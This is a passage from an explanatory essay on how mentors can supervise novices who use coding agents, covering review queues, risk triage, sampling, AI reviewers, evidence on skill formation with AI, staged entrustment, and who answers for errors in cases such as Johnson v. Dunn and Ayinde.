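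It therefore makes more sense to limit the hours of review that novices can generate. The mentor could give each novice a daily budget of perhaps 90 minutes of review and let them decide how many agents to run within it. This would reward novices who submit clear, well-tested changes, because they would get more of them through. The number of novices still matters for teaching, because each one needs time to talk with the mentor, however little code they submit.

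### Smaller changes and a shorter queue

Limiting the size of changes would counter the growth that two-thirds of LeadDev's respondents reported. In the simple queue model, splitting each change in half keeps the load the same but halves the average wait, if each half takes half as long to read and arrives separately. The mentor is also less likely to skim a short change. Harjot Gill, CodeRabbit's chief executive, told Kerner that nobody can read the larger changes line by line and still do the rest of their job, so people skim.

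Reviewing small changes separately can miss defects that appear only when the changes are combined. For example, five small changes to a billing system can each look correct even if the whole system charges customers twice. The mentor therefore needs to review the plan first and test the complete result at the end, and both tasks should count toward the mentor's load.

An organisation can also limit how many changes each novice may have waiting for review. If four novices may each have two, the queue can't exceed eight changes, or about four hours of reviewing. A novice who reaches the limit has to stop submitting and could use the time to test the changes already in the queue. The limit slows submissions, as novices' own working speed did before they had agents. It will frustrate novices, but without it the extra work would have waited in the queue or gone through with less scrutiny.

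The mentor can save time by refusing novices' changes that come without evidence that they work, such as the result of a refund test. In an earlier article, *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works*, Osmani argues that a developer who submits a change without showing that it works has passed the work to someone else. Nobody appears to have tested how much mentor time any of these limits saves.

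### Reading the risky changes first

Triage means giving more review to changes that could do more harm. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes supervising many agents as triage of scarce human attention, and argues that people shouldn't have to take part in every decision. Gill recommends sorting changes by what could fail and how far the damage would spread, regardless of who wrote them. Changes to payments, access rules or database structure would go to an engineer responsible for that area.

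Suppose four novices submit a total of 16 changes a day, and four of those changes count as high-risk under the rules. The mentor spends 45 minutes on each high-risk change, then picks three of the other 12 at random and spends 30 minutes on each. This takes 4.5 hours and cuts the load from 100% to 56%, but nine changes go unread every day.

Whether this is a good exchange depends on how well the rules sort the changes. If the four high-risk changes account for 80% of the potential harm, the mentor still reads changes that account for 85% of it, and reads the worst ones more carefully than before. If the rules sort no better than chance, that 85% falls to about 44%. Sorting well seems difficult, since 68% of LeadDev's respondents said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny.

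The novice shouldn't decide which changes go to the mentor, since they may not recognise a dangerous one. The agent's description of a change shouldn't determine this either. Rules based on what the change touches are safer because the system can apply them automatically. For example, any change to the files that control refunds could go to the mentor, even if the novice describes it as a change of wording. These rules will still miss some dangerous changes, because a harmless-looking file may affect payments in a way nobody has documented.

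CodeRabbit goes further with its own engineers. Gill said that most of its low-risk changes ship without human review, and that the company tracks the defects each engineer introduces. Engineers who ship risky changes without asking for a review lose this freedom until their record improves. This approach suits experienced engineers better than novices, and it depends on somebody finding the defects, which may take months when they cause no obvious errors.

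### What random sampling can reveal

Reading a few of the changes sorted as low-risk, chosen at random, helps the mentor catch any that were sorted wrongly. It also gives a fairer picture of the unread work than choosing by instinct, which can favour changes that are easy or interesting to read. Novices who know the mentor may read any change have a reason to check all of them.

Sampling is better for estimating the size of a problem than for preventing it. In the example, the mentor samples 60 low-risk changes over 20 working days. Suppose 5% of such changes contain a silent defect and the mentor catches 57% of the defects in the changes they read, as the advanced programmers did in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. The mentor would find fewer than two defects in the month on average, and would have an 18% chance of finding none.

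A month in which the mentor finds no defects is weak evidence that the unread changes are safe. If the mentor reads 60 changes and finds no defects, the true share of changes with a silent defect could still be as high as about 8.5%, at 95% confidence. The mentor could learn more by sampling heavily when a novice or an agent is new and reducing the sample only after several months. If the mentor finds a serious defect, it makes sense to go back and check similar changes that nobody read.

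### AI as the first reader

Many organisations already use AI to reduce the load. In LeadDev's survey, 47% of respondents said their organisation relies on coding agents to review code that the same agents wrote. Osmani has agents sort the incoming changes to his own projects and says this has changed how he spends his time.

An AI reviewer could save the mentor time by finding ordinary mistakes while the novice can still fix them. If this reduced the mentor's reading time from 30 minutes to 20, the load with four novices would fall from 100% to 67%. But AI comments take time to read, and many don't lead to any changes. Kodus' *State of AI Code Review 2026* (2026), which draws on data from the company's own review tool, found that developers turned about a third of 180,739 suggestions into code. The share had risen from 25% to 48% in eight months. The unused suggestions weren't necessarily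 wrong, since developers may ignore good advice, but somebody still had to deal with them.

In LeadDev's survey, 74% of respondents said that a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. This catches false alarms, but not the defects the tool misses. If an agent wrote code based on a mistaken assumption about refunds, a review tool running the same model may well make the same assumption and flag nothing. Paul Nashawaty, an industry analyst whom Kerner interviewed, would not rely on an agent for the final check of its own code.

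An AI reviewer is therefore safer when it can add changes to the mentor's list but not remove them. It can send a change back to the novice or move a low-risk change into the high-risk group. If it can also take changes out of that group, one wrong judgement lets a dangerous change take effect without the mentor reading it. The mentor saves less time under this rule. The mentor should also still form an initial judgement of the high-risk changes before reading the AI's comments.

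## Do novices learn enough for supervision to be withdrawn?

A mentor with a full review queue can safely supervise less only if the novices have learned to catch the agent's errors themselves. Some people who work with AI learn as much as people who work without it, but others learn much less while producing equally good work, so a mentor can't judge from the work alone who is ready. No published study appears to have followed novices who ran agents under a mentor until the mentor stepped back, so the evidence comes from older forms of training and shorter experiments with AI.

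### How apprentices learn judgement

In *Situated Learning* (1991), Jean Lave and Etienne Wenger argued that newcomers learn a trade by doing real but limited parts of it. One of their examples was tailors' apprentices in Liberia, who began with hems and buttons, then learned to sew and, last, to cut cloth. An apprentice can resew a badly placed button, but a bad cut ruins the cloth. By the time apprentices were allowed to cut, they had handled many finished garments and knew how the pieces should fit together.

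Lave and Wenger also described apprentice butchers who did real work but learned little of the trade. They spent their days at a supermarket's wrapping machine, where they couldn't watch the experienced butchers cut meat.

Allan Collins, John Seely Brown and Susan Newman applied apprenticeship to reading, writing and mathematics in the late 1980s. Because a pupil can't watch a teacher think the way an apprentice tailor can watch a master cut, the teacher has to think aloud (modelling), then give hints and feedback while the pupil tries (coaching), and gradually withdraw the help (fading). They described how the mathematician Alan Schoenfeld invited students to bring problems he hadn't seen, so that they could watch him try wrong approaches and notice that they were wrong.

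An agent can remove any of these steps. It does the small, safe tasks that correspond to hems and buttons, and it lets a novice start with a whole application, which is closer to cutting the cloth. A mentor who only reviews finished changes never shows the novice how an expert would have approached the problem. The agent's help doesn't fade, because it will write all the code in the novice's second year as readily as in the first week.

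### What a robot took from surgical trainees

*Learning to Work With Intelligent Machines* (Beane, 2020) describes how surgical robots removed most of the practice from an apprenticeship that had worked well. In traditional prostate surgery, a senior resident and the attending surgeon operated together, often with the resident leading. With a robot, the attending could do nearly everything from a console. Attendings knew that residents needed practice, but also that residents would be slower and make more mistakes, so a resident might operate for less than 15 minutes in a four-hour procedure. Beane told UC Santa Barbara that residents get ten to twenty times less practice.

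Beane's academic paper on this research, *Shadow Learning* (2018), drew on two years of observation at five sites and interviews at 13 teaching hospitals. Only a minority of the trainees in robotic surgery became competent. This minority specialised early, rehearsed away from the operating theatre, and operated near the limit of their ability with little expert supervision, although the rules required more. Some sought out attending surgeons who knew less about the robot than they did and were therefore more willing to let them operate.

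This finding is awkward for anyone designing oversight, because some of the trainees who learned had escaped it. The research was about how people learned and didn't measure harm to patients, so it doesn't show that their approach was safe. But it does suggest that an organisation should plan for novices to struggle with real work where mistakes do little harm, before they find less suitable places themselves.

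Beane also describes a bank where junior analysts pulled reports from software and senior partners interpreted them. One group ignored this division and did the analysis together. The work was slower, and the juniors introduced mistakes that were difficult to catch. But the juniors learned how to value a company, and teaching them led the group to discover that different software packages' valuations of the same company sometimes differed by billions of dollars, which the group might never have noticed under the usual division of work.

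The attending at least kept practising with the robot, but when an agent does the work, the novice and the mentor may both get no practice.

### Learning something new with an AI assistant

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised trial with 52 developers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio. Half had access to a chat assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

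Anthropic, where Shen and Tamkin did the research, reports that the developers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it 67%. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. Either gap is large for half an hour's work, and the AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that chance could explain. The gap was widest on debugging questions. The group without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them, which was probably useful practice for finding an agent's mistakes.

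How people used the assistant seemed to matter more than whether they had it.

| How participants used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only conceptual questions | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
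| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Relied on it to fix or check code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, slightly more than the group without AI, and the 12 in the bottom three averaged about 33%. These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own approach, so people who were keener to learn may have asked more questions. A mentor could still reasonably worry about a novice who keeps asking the agent to fix things, because that approach was the slowest in this trial and had the lowest scores.

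The trial tested a chat assistant, not an agent. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with agents, because people using them don't have to spend time working out what to ask. The quiz also came right after the tasks, so it didn't measure how much people remembered a month later. The trial also didn't compare AI help with human help.

The trial by Balepur and colleagues did use an agent, though it tested students' understanding of their own code rather than lasting skill. After building their game, the students had to add features without the agent. Those who had used the agent started with more accurate code but were not much better at extending it. They did worse than the other students after adjustment for the quality of the starting code.

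In that trial, students who said they understood their code generally did understand it better than those who didn't. Novices' confidence that their work is correct is a poor guide to whether it has silent defects, but mentors may get a more informative answer by asking "do you understand how this works?", at least when the answer has no consequences for the novice.

### Good work with AI, weaker work without it

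The gap between assisted and unaided work can be very large. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly a thousand high-school students access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Some had an ordinary chat interface, while others had a version with guardrails that gave hints instead of solutions.

| | Practice grades, compared with no AI | Later exam without AI, compared with no AI |
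|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chat with guardrails | 127% higher | No detectable difference |

The guardrails largely removed the harm, which is encouraging because they were instructions to the same model. But students with guardrails more than doubled their practice grades without clearly doing better on the exam. A teacher who looked only at practice grades would have badly overestimated how much both groups had learned. The students may have made the same mistake, since Knowledge at Wharton reports that those who used AI were too optimistic about their learning.

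Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of overestimate directly in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*. The 124 adult participants solved logic puzzles alone, then for 20 minutes with or without the option of AI help, then alone again. Each request for help revealed the correct position of one object and took a fraction of a point off their score.

When the researchers predicted people's final performance from the middle phase, they overestimated those who had used AI by 0.22 correct placements a minute and underestimated the others by 0.15. The overestimate was only about 6% of the AI users' actual performance. The random assignment gives firmer evidence of a drawback. In the final phase, people who had been offered cheap help were as accurate as the rest but averaged 112 seconds a puzzle, compared with 92 for people who had been offered none.

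In the experiment, people who worked longer on a puzzle before asking the AI for help gained more skill. Once the analysis accounted for that time, frequent requests for help did not predict a smaller gain. A mentor could therefore let novices use the agent freely but ask them to attempt a diagnosis first. However, the AI was simulated and always right, so participants had no errors to catch.

The evidence over longer periods is observational. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Yao couldn't see who used AI, so looked for signs of it, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. After ChatGPT's release, users whose practice showed these signs one standard deviation more strongly gained about 18 fewer rating points, or 6% of the average gain.

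That link was smaller and not statistically significant among users who had reached elite contests with supervised finals and no AI. Recent entrants to one of these contests tended to be on higher-scoring teams if their practice had shifted further towards the AI-like pattern. Yao suggests that some people use AI to practise and others use it to avoid practising, and that the contests' qualifying rounds filter out the second group. This fits the results, but people can also solve a problem on the first try because they are skilled or chose an easy one.

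### Novices who learn more with AI

AI doesn't always reduce learning. Fan's review, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), describes a supervised experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people. Access to an AI assistant raised their later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. People who asked for explanations gained most, while those who used the assistant to write text lost their gains once they no longer had it. Trials by Liu and colleagues with 1,222 people found an overall loss of about 0.42 standard deviations, concentrated among people who asked for solutions instead of hints.

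Law students also did well in a University of Minnesota study described in Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*. Upper-level students used AI early in a project and then worked without it. Those who had used AI did better in the later stage too, which one of the researchers said surprised the team in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*.

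The trial closest to a workplace with novices and experts involved 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms. David Autor and colleagues gave some of them an AI drafting tool for three months and then tested everyone without it. The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026) reports that the lawyers who had used the tool scored 0.32 standard deviations higher on average than those who had not. Among senior lawyers, the difference was 0.45 standard deviations. Junior lawyers who had used the tool showed no average gain, but more of them did well and more did badly than junior lawyers who had not used it.

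The juniors had gained the most while they had the tool. A firm that compared its juniors' assisted drafts would have seen nearly everyone improving, and could easily have withdrawn supervision from those who were falling behind. The researchers' explanation, that AI speeds up learning for some juniors and replaces it for others, is plausible, although the trial didn't randomise how lawyers used the tool. If it is right, a mentor can't use an average result, good or bad, to judge whether a particular novice is ready.

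### Help that leaves the novice something to do

The difference between hints and answers applies to mentors as well as to AI, but hints can be too vague. Fan describes a semester-long trial by Alsaiari and colleagues in which 329 students received different kinds of AI feedback. Those given direct instructions had almost three times the odds of revising their work compared with those given only questions to reflect on, and feedback that combined the two worked best. The trial counted revisions, which aren't the same as learning. Still, a mentor who says only "something is wrong here" may be asking more than a beginner can manage. The mentor could instead say, "Check what happens when a customer gets a full refund, then tell me why," which gives the novice a place to start and leaves the diagnosis to them.

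AI can help people give this kind of feedback. *Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) tested a tool that suggested replies to online mathematics tutors when a pupil made a mistake. Tutors could edit or ignore the suggestions, and pupils never saw the tool. In a randomised trial with 783 tutors, pupils passed the short end-of-session test 66% of the time when their tutor had access to the tool and 62% when the tutor didn't. For the lowest-rated tutors, the pass rate rose from 56% to 65%.

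Tutors with the tool were more likely to ask pupils to explain their reasoning and less likely to offer generic praise. A tool that prompts inexperienced mentors to ask better questions could be worth trying in an organisation with many novices. Experienced mentors would probably gain less, as the better tutors did in the trial. End-of-year test scores did not improve significantly, and Wang and colleagues left for later work the question of whether tutors keep the skill without the tool. The tutors were learners too, so their results with the tool may overstate what they can do without it.

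Novices can also set their own limits. In *Verification-Conditioned Use* (Bastos and Ribeiro, 2026), 13 interns and junior developers in Brazil said they decide when to use AI mainly by whether they can check the result. One said she used it only for things she already knew how to do, because otherwise she couldn't judge the output.

That rule is sensible for safety, but it depends on the novice having learned to do the task some other way. Bastos and Ribeiro describe this difficulty as a "formative paradox", in which shallow learning with AI makes it harder to build the judgement people need to use AI well. The participants described their own habits and tended to deny depending on AI, so their actual use may have been less disciplined. A mentor could have a novice do the first few tasks of each kind by hand, including the debugging, before handing that kind of task to the agent.

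### Do mentors keep their own skill?

Mentors also get less practice when they spend the day approving agents' output. The most cited evidence that experts can lose skill this way is a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find polyps (Budzyń et al., 2025). In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI arrived and in 22.4% in the three months after.

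If the AI caused the whole drop, about one patient in 17 had an adenoma that doctors would previously have found but now missed. But the study compared two periods, and other things changed between them. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies had nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. Even with AI, the detection rate in the later period was about 25%, below the earlier rate without it. Lost skill alone doesn't easily explain that, since the AI was there to help, but a different mix of patients or a heavier workload might.

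Three months is also a short time for very experienced doctors to lose a skill. They might instead have got used to the AI pointing things out and searched less actively when it was off, which could be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. The study can't distinguish these explanations. It gives organisations good reason to measure their mentors' unaided catch rate from time to time, but it is a weak basis for predicting how fast that rate will fall.

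A mentor may be at greater risk of losing skill than the endoscopists, who were still holding the instrument. Beane found that technology can move experts, as well as trainees, away from the work. For example, surgeons at the console couldn't see if a robot's arm was pressing on the patient. Mentors can keep in practice by regularly doing tasks themselves, preferably with the novice watching. This leaves less time for review, but it gives the novice some of the expert demonstration that is otherwise lost when an agent does the work.

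Organisations will also need new mentors. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) argues that today's gains from AI come mainly from people who built their judgement before AI existed, while companies hire fewer of the juniors who would replace them.

### Can novices teach their mentors about agents?

Novices often know the tools better than their mentors do, so it seems natural for each to teach the other. Kellogg and colleagues examined this idea in 2023 by interviewing 78 junior consultants at Boston Consulting Group who had recently taken part in an experiment with GPT-4. The researchers asked how the juniors would deal with their managers' worries about using generative AI, such as inaccurate output.

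Much of the juniors' advice differed from what AI experts recommended. The juniors proposed changing people's habits, for example by training users or agreeing on rules within a project team, whereas experts would have changed the system itself or how the company deployed it. The juniors were fluent with the technology but had little insight into how it fails. They also didn't understand its capabilities very deeply, which isn't surprising for something so new.

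The consultants reported what they would advise, and GPT-4 was a few months old at the time. Novices in 2026 have had much longer to learn, although their agents also change every few months. A mentor can still learn a lot from a novice about what an agent can do and how to operate it. But neither should treat the novice's advice about controlling risk as expert advice, and both may need help from someone who knows how agents fail.

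### Entrusting one task at a time

Medicine withdraws supervision gradually through entrustment, a supervisor's decision to let a trainee do a named task with a stated, lower level of supervision. *Patient safety during final-year clerkships* (Czeskleba, Holzhausen and Peters, 2019) lists five levels: the trainee may observe, work under direct supervision, work under indirect supervision, work with a distant supervisor, or supervise others. A trainee can be at a different level for each task, so nobody has to decide whether they are ready in general.

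Czeskleba and colleagues interviewed 11 doctors who supervised final-year medical students in Berlin. The doctors described the confusion that entrustment is supposed to prevent. Supervisors often didn't know what training a student had had, and might assign a task without checking that the student could do it. For some procedures, such as inserting a catheter into a vein, students taught and supervised each other with no doctor involved. The doctors, interviewed after a workshop on entrustment, expected it to make patients safer, but the study didn't measure whether it did.

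Drivers crash far more often once they stop practising with a supervisor and start driving alone. Gregersen, Nyberg and Berg (2003) compared Swedish learners practising with a supervisor with newly licensed drivers. Between 1994 and 2000, there were 444 injury crashes during practice drives and 13,657 among drivers in their first two years with a licence. New drivers also drive much more, but after allowing for that, their risk was still about ten times higher than the learners'. In the United States, Gershon and colleagues (2018) put cameras in the cars of 90 teenagers. Crashes and near-crashes were about eight times as frequent in their first three months of driving alone as in their last three months with a supervisor.

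Even so, the Swedish researchers estimated that supervised practice prevented about 30 times as much harm after licensing as it caused during practice. But a learner's clean record is partly due to the supervisor, who points out hazards and can choose an easy route. A novice's clean record under a mentor can likewise overstate how well the novice would do alone.

The risk then falls with experience. Mayhew, Simpson and Pak (2003) found that new drivers' crash rate in Nova Scotia dropped by 41% over their first seven months. Many places therefore restrict new drivers for a while, for example by banning them from driving late at night or with several teenage passengers. A mentor could similarly begin by dropping the sign-off requirement only for small, reversible changes, and check the novice's work most closely just after dropping it.

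### An example: changes to refund rules

Suppose a novice uses an agent to change how a billing system calculates refunds. The mentor defines the task narrowly and excludes changes to stored payment details, access rights or the structure of the database. The five levels might then look like this:

| Level | What the novice may do |
|---|---|
| 1. Observe | Watch the mentor direct the agent and check its work |
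| 2. Direct supervision | Direct the agent with the mentor present |
| 3. Indirect supervision | Work alone, with the mentor's sign-off before anything takes effect |
| 4. Distant supervision | Put refund changes into effect alone, while the mentor samples them later |
| 5. Supervise others | Give sign-off on another novice's refund changes |

The step from level 3 to level 4 matters most, because a silent defect can then reach customers without the mentor seeing it. The novice's record of finished work, the obvious evidence of readiness, can be nearly useless for this decision. If the agent gets 90% of refund changes right, a novice who approves everything without looking has a 74% chance of getting at least nine out of ten right.

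A better test would use 20 refund changes in a copy of the system. The mentor plants a silent defect in ten of them and leaves the other ten correct. For each change, the novice writes down what a correct version must do, then checks the work with ordinary tools such as tests and a debugger, but without help from the agent or the mentor. To pass, the novice must find at least eight of the defects and also accept at least eight of the correct changes, so that no one can pass by rejecting everything.

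| Novice's true catch rate | Chance of finding at least 8 of 10 defects | Chance of finding at least 16 of 20 defects |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1% | Less than 0.1% |
| 60% | 17% | 5% |
| 80% | 68% | 63% |
| 90% | 93% | 96% |

A test with ten defects stops nearly all weak checkers, but one in six novices with a 60% catch rate would pass by luck. With twenty defects, one in 20 would. The calculation assumes that all the defects are equally hard to find, which real ones aren't, so the mentor should include some that previously got past a careful reviewer. A novice who narrowly fails can practise and try again with new defects.

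Testing novices without an agent shows whether they can notice defects on their own, which they will have to do if the agent repeats its own mistake when it checks the code. The test is artificial, though, because novices will have an agent at work. The mentor could therefore run a second test with the agent available to see whether it helps the novice find more defects or leads them to abandon correct judgements.

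If the agent introduces a silent defect in 10% of changes, a novice who catches 80% of those defects misses two in every 100 changes, while one who catches 40% misses six. Whether missing two is acceptable depends on what a wrong refund costs and how easily the company can correct it. The mentor could limit the harm by capping the size of refunds that new code can issue automatically.

People also check more carefully when they know they are taking a test. The mentor should therefore continue to plant occasional defects in ordinary work, with a block that stops the defective changes from taking effect. The mentor should tell the novice about this practice beforehand. At level 4, the mentor would sample a large share of the work at first. Repeating the test after three months would show whether the skill had lasted, which almost none of the learning experiments measured.

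Nobody has tested this scheme with novices and agents. Preparing good defects would take a mentor several hours, but the mentor can reuse them with other novices if the novices don't share the answers. The entrustment should lapse when the billing system changes substantially or the organisation switches to a different agent, because the novice may not recognise the new errors. It also covers only refunds, because a novice who finds every refund defect may miss a dangerous change to access rights. The mentor would still need to sign off on those changes.

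## Who answers for an error that both people missed?

Suppose a novice's agent rewrites a company's refund rules, the mentor signs off on the change, and for three months the system pays some customers twice. When somebody asks whose fault it was, they are really asking four questions:

- Who caused the error? The agent wrote the faulty code, and the novice's instructions never mentioned partial refunds.
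- Who had a duty to check? The novice had to test the change, and the mentor had to review it.
- Who had the power to prevent it? The mentor could have rejected the change. The manager who gave the mentor six novices could have given them fewer.
- Who bears the punishment? Probably the mentor, whose name is on the approval.

An organisation that goes straight to the last question may punish this mentor and then give the next one six novices too.

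### Many hands and the moral crumple zone

The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) called this kind of difficulty the "problem of many hands". So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson argued for judging each person by what they contributed, and by whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that person may have known or controlled little. He also rejected blaming the whole group, because nobody learns from that what they should have done differently.

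By that standard, not knowing about the refund defect is a poor excuse for a mentor who had a free afternoon but approved the change without reading it, and a much better one for a mentor whose manager allowed ten minutes for a review that needed an hour.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for situations where a person is blamed for the failure of an automated system they had little control over. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the person absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it.

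A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 partly fits this description. A test car that Uber was running in self-driving mode killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, and the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Federal investigators also criticised Uber's supervision of its drivers, and the company had recently reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one.

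A mentor becomes a moral crumple zone when an organisation requires their approval but doesn't give them the time, information or authority to refuse it. The public may blame the mentor too, since people in experiments by Nyilasy and colleagues blamed an employee more when the employee's partner was an AI. A mentor who had the time, information and authority to refuse but approved the work without reading it is at fault.

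### What lawyers owe when they supervise

Law firms are a useful case because the profession writes down its duties to supervise and courts publish their reasons for punishing people. Most US states base their rules for lawyers on models from the American Bar Association (ABA), whose *Rule 5.1* covers the supervision of other lawyers. North Dakota Courts' *Rule 5.1 Responsibilities of Partners, Managers, and Supervisory Lawyers* (2006), a state version, requires partners and managers to make reasonable efforts to put measures in place that give reasonable assurance that the firm's lawyers follow the rules. A lawyer who directly supervises another must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the supervised lawyer follows them.

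Supervisors answer for another lawyer's violation only if they ordered it, knowingly approved it, or learned of it in time to avoid or reduce the harm and failed to act. The American Bar Association's *Rule 5.3* sets similar duties toward people who aren't lawyers, such as paralegals.

In July 2024, the ABA's Formal Opinion 512 applied these duties to generative AI. Managers must set clear policies on its use, and supervisors must make reasonable efforts to ensure that lawyers and staff comply with their professional duties when they use it. Those efforts include training them in the tools' risks. The amount of checking the output needs depends on the tool and the task.

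Under these rules, a supervisor must make a reasonable effort but doesn't have to guarantee a perfect result. A lawyer who signs a filing in an American federal court makes a different commitment, generally certifying that, after reasonable inquiry, existing law supports its legal arguments. State courts can be just as strict. Bloomberg Law's *LA Lawyer Sanctioned After Opposing Counsel Claims AI Misuse* (2025) reports that a California appeal court ordered a lawyer to pay $7,500 over a brief with fabricated quotations, and held that whoever signs a brief is responsible for its content, whether or not AI was involved.

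A mentor's sign-off could mean "I supervised this reasonably" or "I vouch for this". An organisation should decide which it means before something goes wrong, because vouching for the work takes far more of the mentor's time.

### Three documents that nobody checked

Three decisions from 2025 concern invented citations in documents that several people had handled. They are *Lacey v. State Farm* in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, *Johnson v. Dunn* in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, and *Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* in England's High Court of Justice.

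| Case | Who used AI | Who signed or filed | Who relied on a colleague's research | Who faced consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Lacey* | A lawyer at one firm | A second firm | The second firm's lawyers | Both firms, but no individual lawyer |
| *Johnson* | A supervising partner | A lawyer he supervised | The signing lawyer and the head of the practice group | All three lawyers, but not the firm |
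| *Ayinde* | Not established; the barrister denied it | A trainee barrister | A solicitor and a paralegal | The barrister, the solicitor and their law centre, but not the paralegal |

In *Lacey*, a lawyer used AI tools to outline a brief and sent the outline to colleagues at another firm without telling them that AI had been used. They didn't ask, and nobody at either firm checked the citations. About nine of the 27 were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited cases didn't exist.

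Michael Wilner, a retired judge whom the court had appointed to handle part of the case, couldn't find two of the citations and emailed the lawyers. They removed those two and sent the brief back the same day with the other errors still in it. Wilner thought this was perhaps the worst part of the affair. The lawyers had treated his email as a request to fix two citations, when it was a reason to check the whole brief. A novice could easily make the same mistake after a mentor finds one defect in an agent's work.

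Wilner called the episode a "collective debacle". He ordered the two firms to pay $31,100, and made each liable for the full amount if the other didn't pay. He also denied every order their client had sought in the dispute, although he accepted that the client was not at fault.

In *Johnson*, the senior person used the AI, which reverses the usual arrangement. A supervising partner added citations from ChatGPT to two motions that another lawyer had drafted. That lawyer looked for typing errors, signed the motions and filed them. He told the court that he didn't normally check citations his supervisors had added.

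The head of the practice group, whose name was also on both motions, didn't read the first one. He scanned the second, whose false citation had come from the partner, and approved it within about 15 minutes. He said he would have read it in more detail if he had been the only reviewer, but the partner had already reviewed it.

The group's unwritten rule was that whoever added a citation checked it. This was a sensible way to divide the work, and it seems to have worked well. An outside firm later examined more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings involving these lawyers and two colleagues, and found no other fabrications. But the rule included no way to detect a skipped check, and after years of good results nobody had a reason to add one.

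The court publicly reprimanded all three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to their licensing bodies. It released the firm, which had warned its lawyers about AI in 2023 and required written permission and full checks when they used it for research. That seems generous, because although the firm's policy told lawyers to verify citations, it did not promise a compulsory check of every citation before filing until the false ones came to light.

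In *Ayinde*, a pupil barrister (a barrister in training) cited five nonexistent cases in a homelessness claim, though AI may not have been involved. The law centre that had hired her relied on barristers' expertise and didn't check their citations. When the opposing side said it couldn't find the cases, the centre's paralegal repeatedly asked her for copies.

A month later, the barrister sent a draft reply that dismissed the errors as "cosmetic". She told the paralegal that she was still learning and asked whether the paralegal or the solicitor could review it. The solicitor approved it, asking only that "I" and "me" be changed to "we". That change made the law centre a joint author of the reply, though nobody there had checked whether it was correct.

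An earlier judge had ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay £2,000 each. The High Court of Justice referred the barrister and the solicitor to their regulators. It found the paralegal blameless because she had taken every question to the right person and followed her supervisor's instructions.

The High Court also found enough evidence to begin contempt proceedings against the barrister but decided not to. One reason was that proceedings against her alone couldn't examine possible failings by the people who had trained her, supervised her and given her work. She said nobody had checked any of her written work during the second half of her training, though her chambers denied that her supervision was inadequate. The judges warned heads of chambers and managing partners that future hearings may examine whether they took practical steps to prevent the misuse of AI.

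Trusting a colleague did not excuse a qualified lawyer in any of these cases if they had put their name to the document. The signing lawyer in *Johnson* and the paralegal in *Ayinde* had both deferred to a senior colleague, but only the lawyer had certified the content. An organisation therefore shouldn't ask novices to certify that an agent's code is correct if they can't judge it. It can ask them to certify that they ran certain tests and reported everything that looked odd.

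A companion case in the same High Court judgment shows that an expert's responsibility also depends on what they were asked to do. A client had used AI tools for his own legal research, and his solicitor relied on that research in documents for the court. Eighteen of the 45 citations were to cases that don't exist. A barrister saw the documents and advised against making the application, but apparently didn't mention the false citations. The court referred the solicitor to his regulator. It did not refer the barrister, who had not put the material before a judge and whose exact advice was in dispute. Similarly, if a novice asks a mentor only about a design, the mentor may reasonably deny having approved the code.

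### What the EU will require of organisations

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the organisation as well as on the overseers it chooses. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override the system's output and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

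An organisation that gave a mentor six novices and no time to review their work would struggle to argue that it had provided the necessary support. But the Act doesn't set a supervision ratio, so regulators and courts will have to decide how much support is enough. An organisation that breaches Article 26 can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. Articles 14 and 26 don't settle who must compensate someone the system has harmed.

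The Act requires at least two competent people to separately verify any match from a remote biometric identification system, such as one that recognises faces in a crowd, before anyone acts on it. Exceptions are possible for the police and border authorities. Separate verification is important because few of the compulsory double checks in the study by Westbrook and colleagues were independent.

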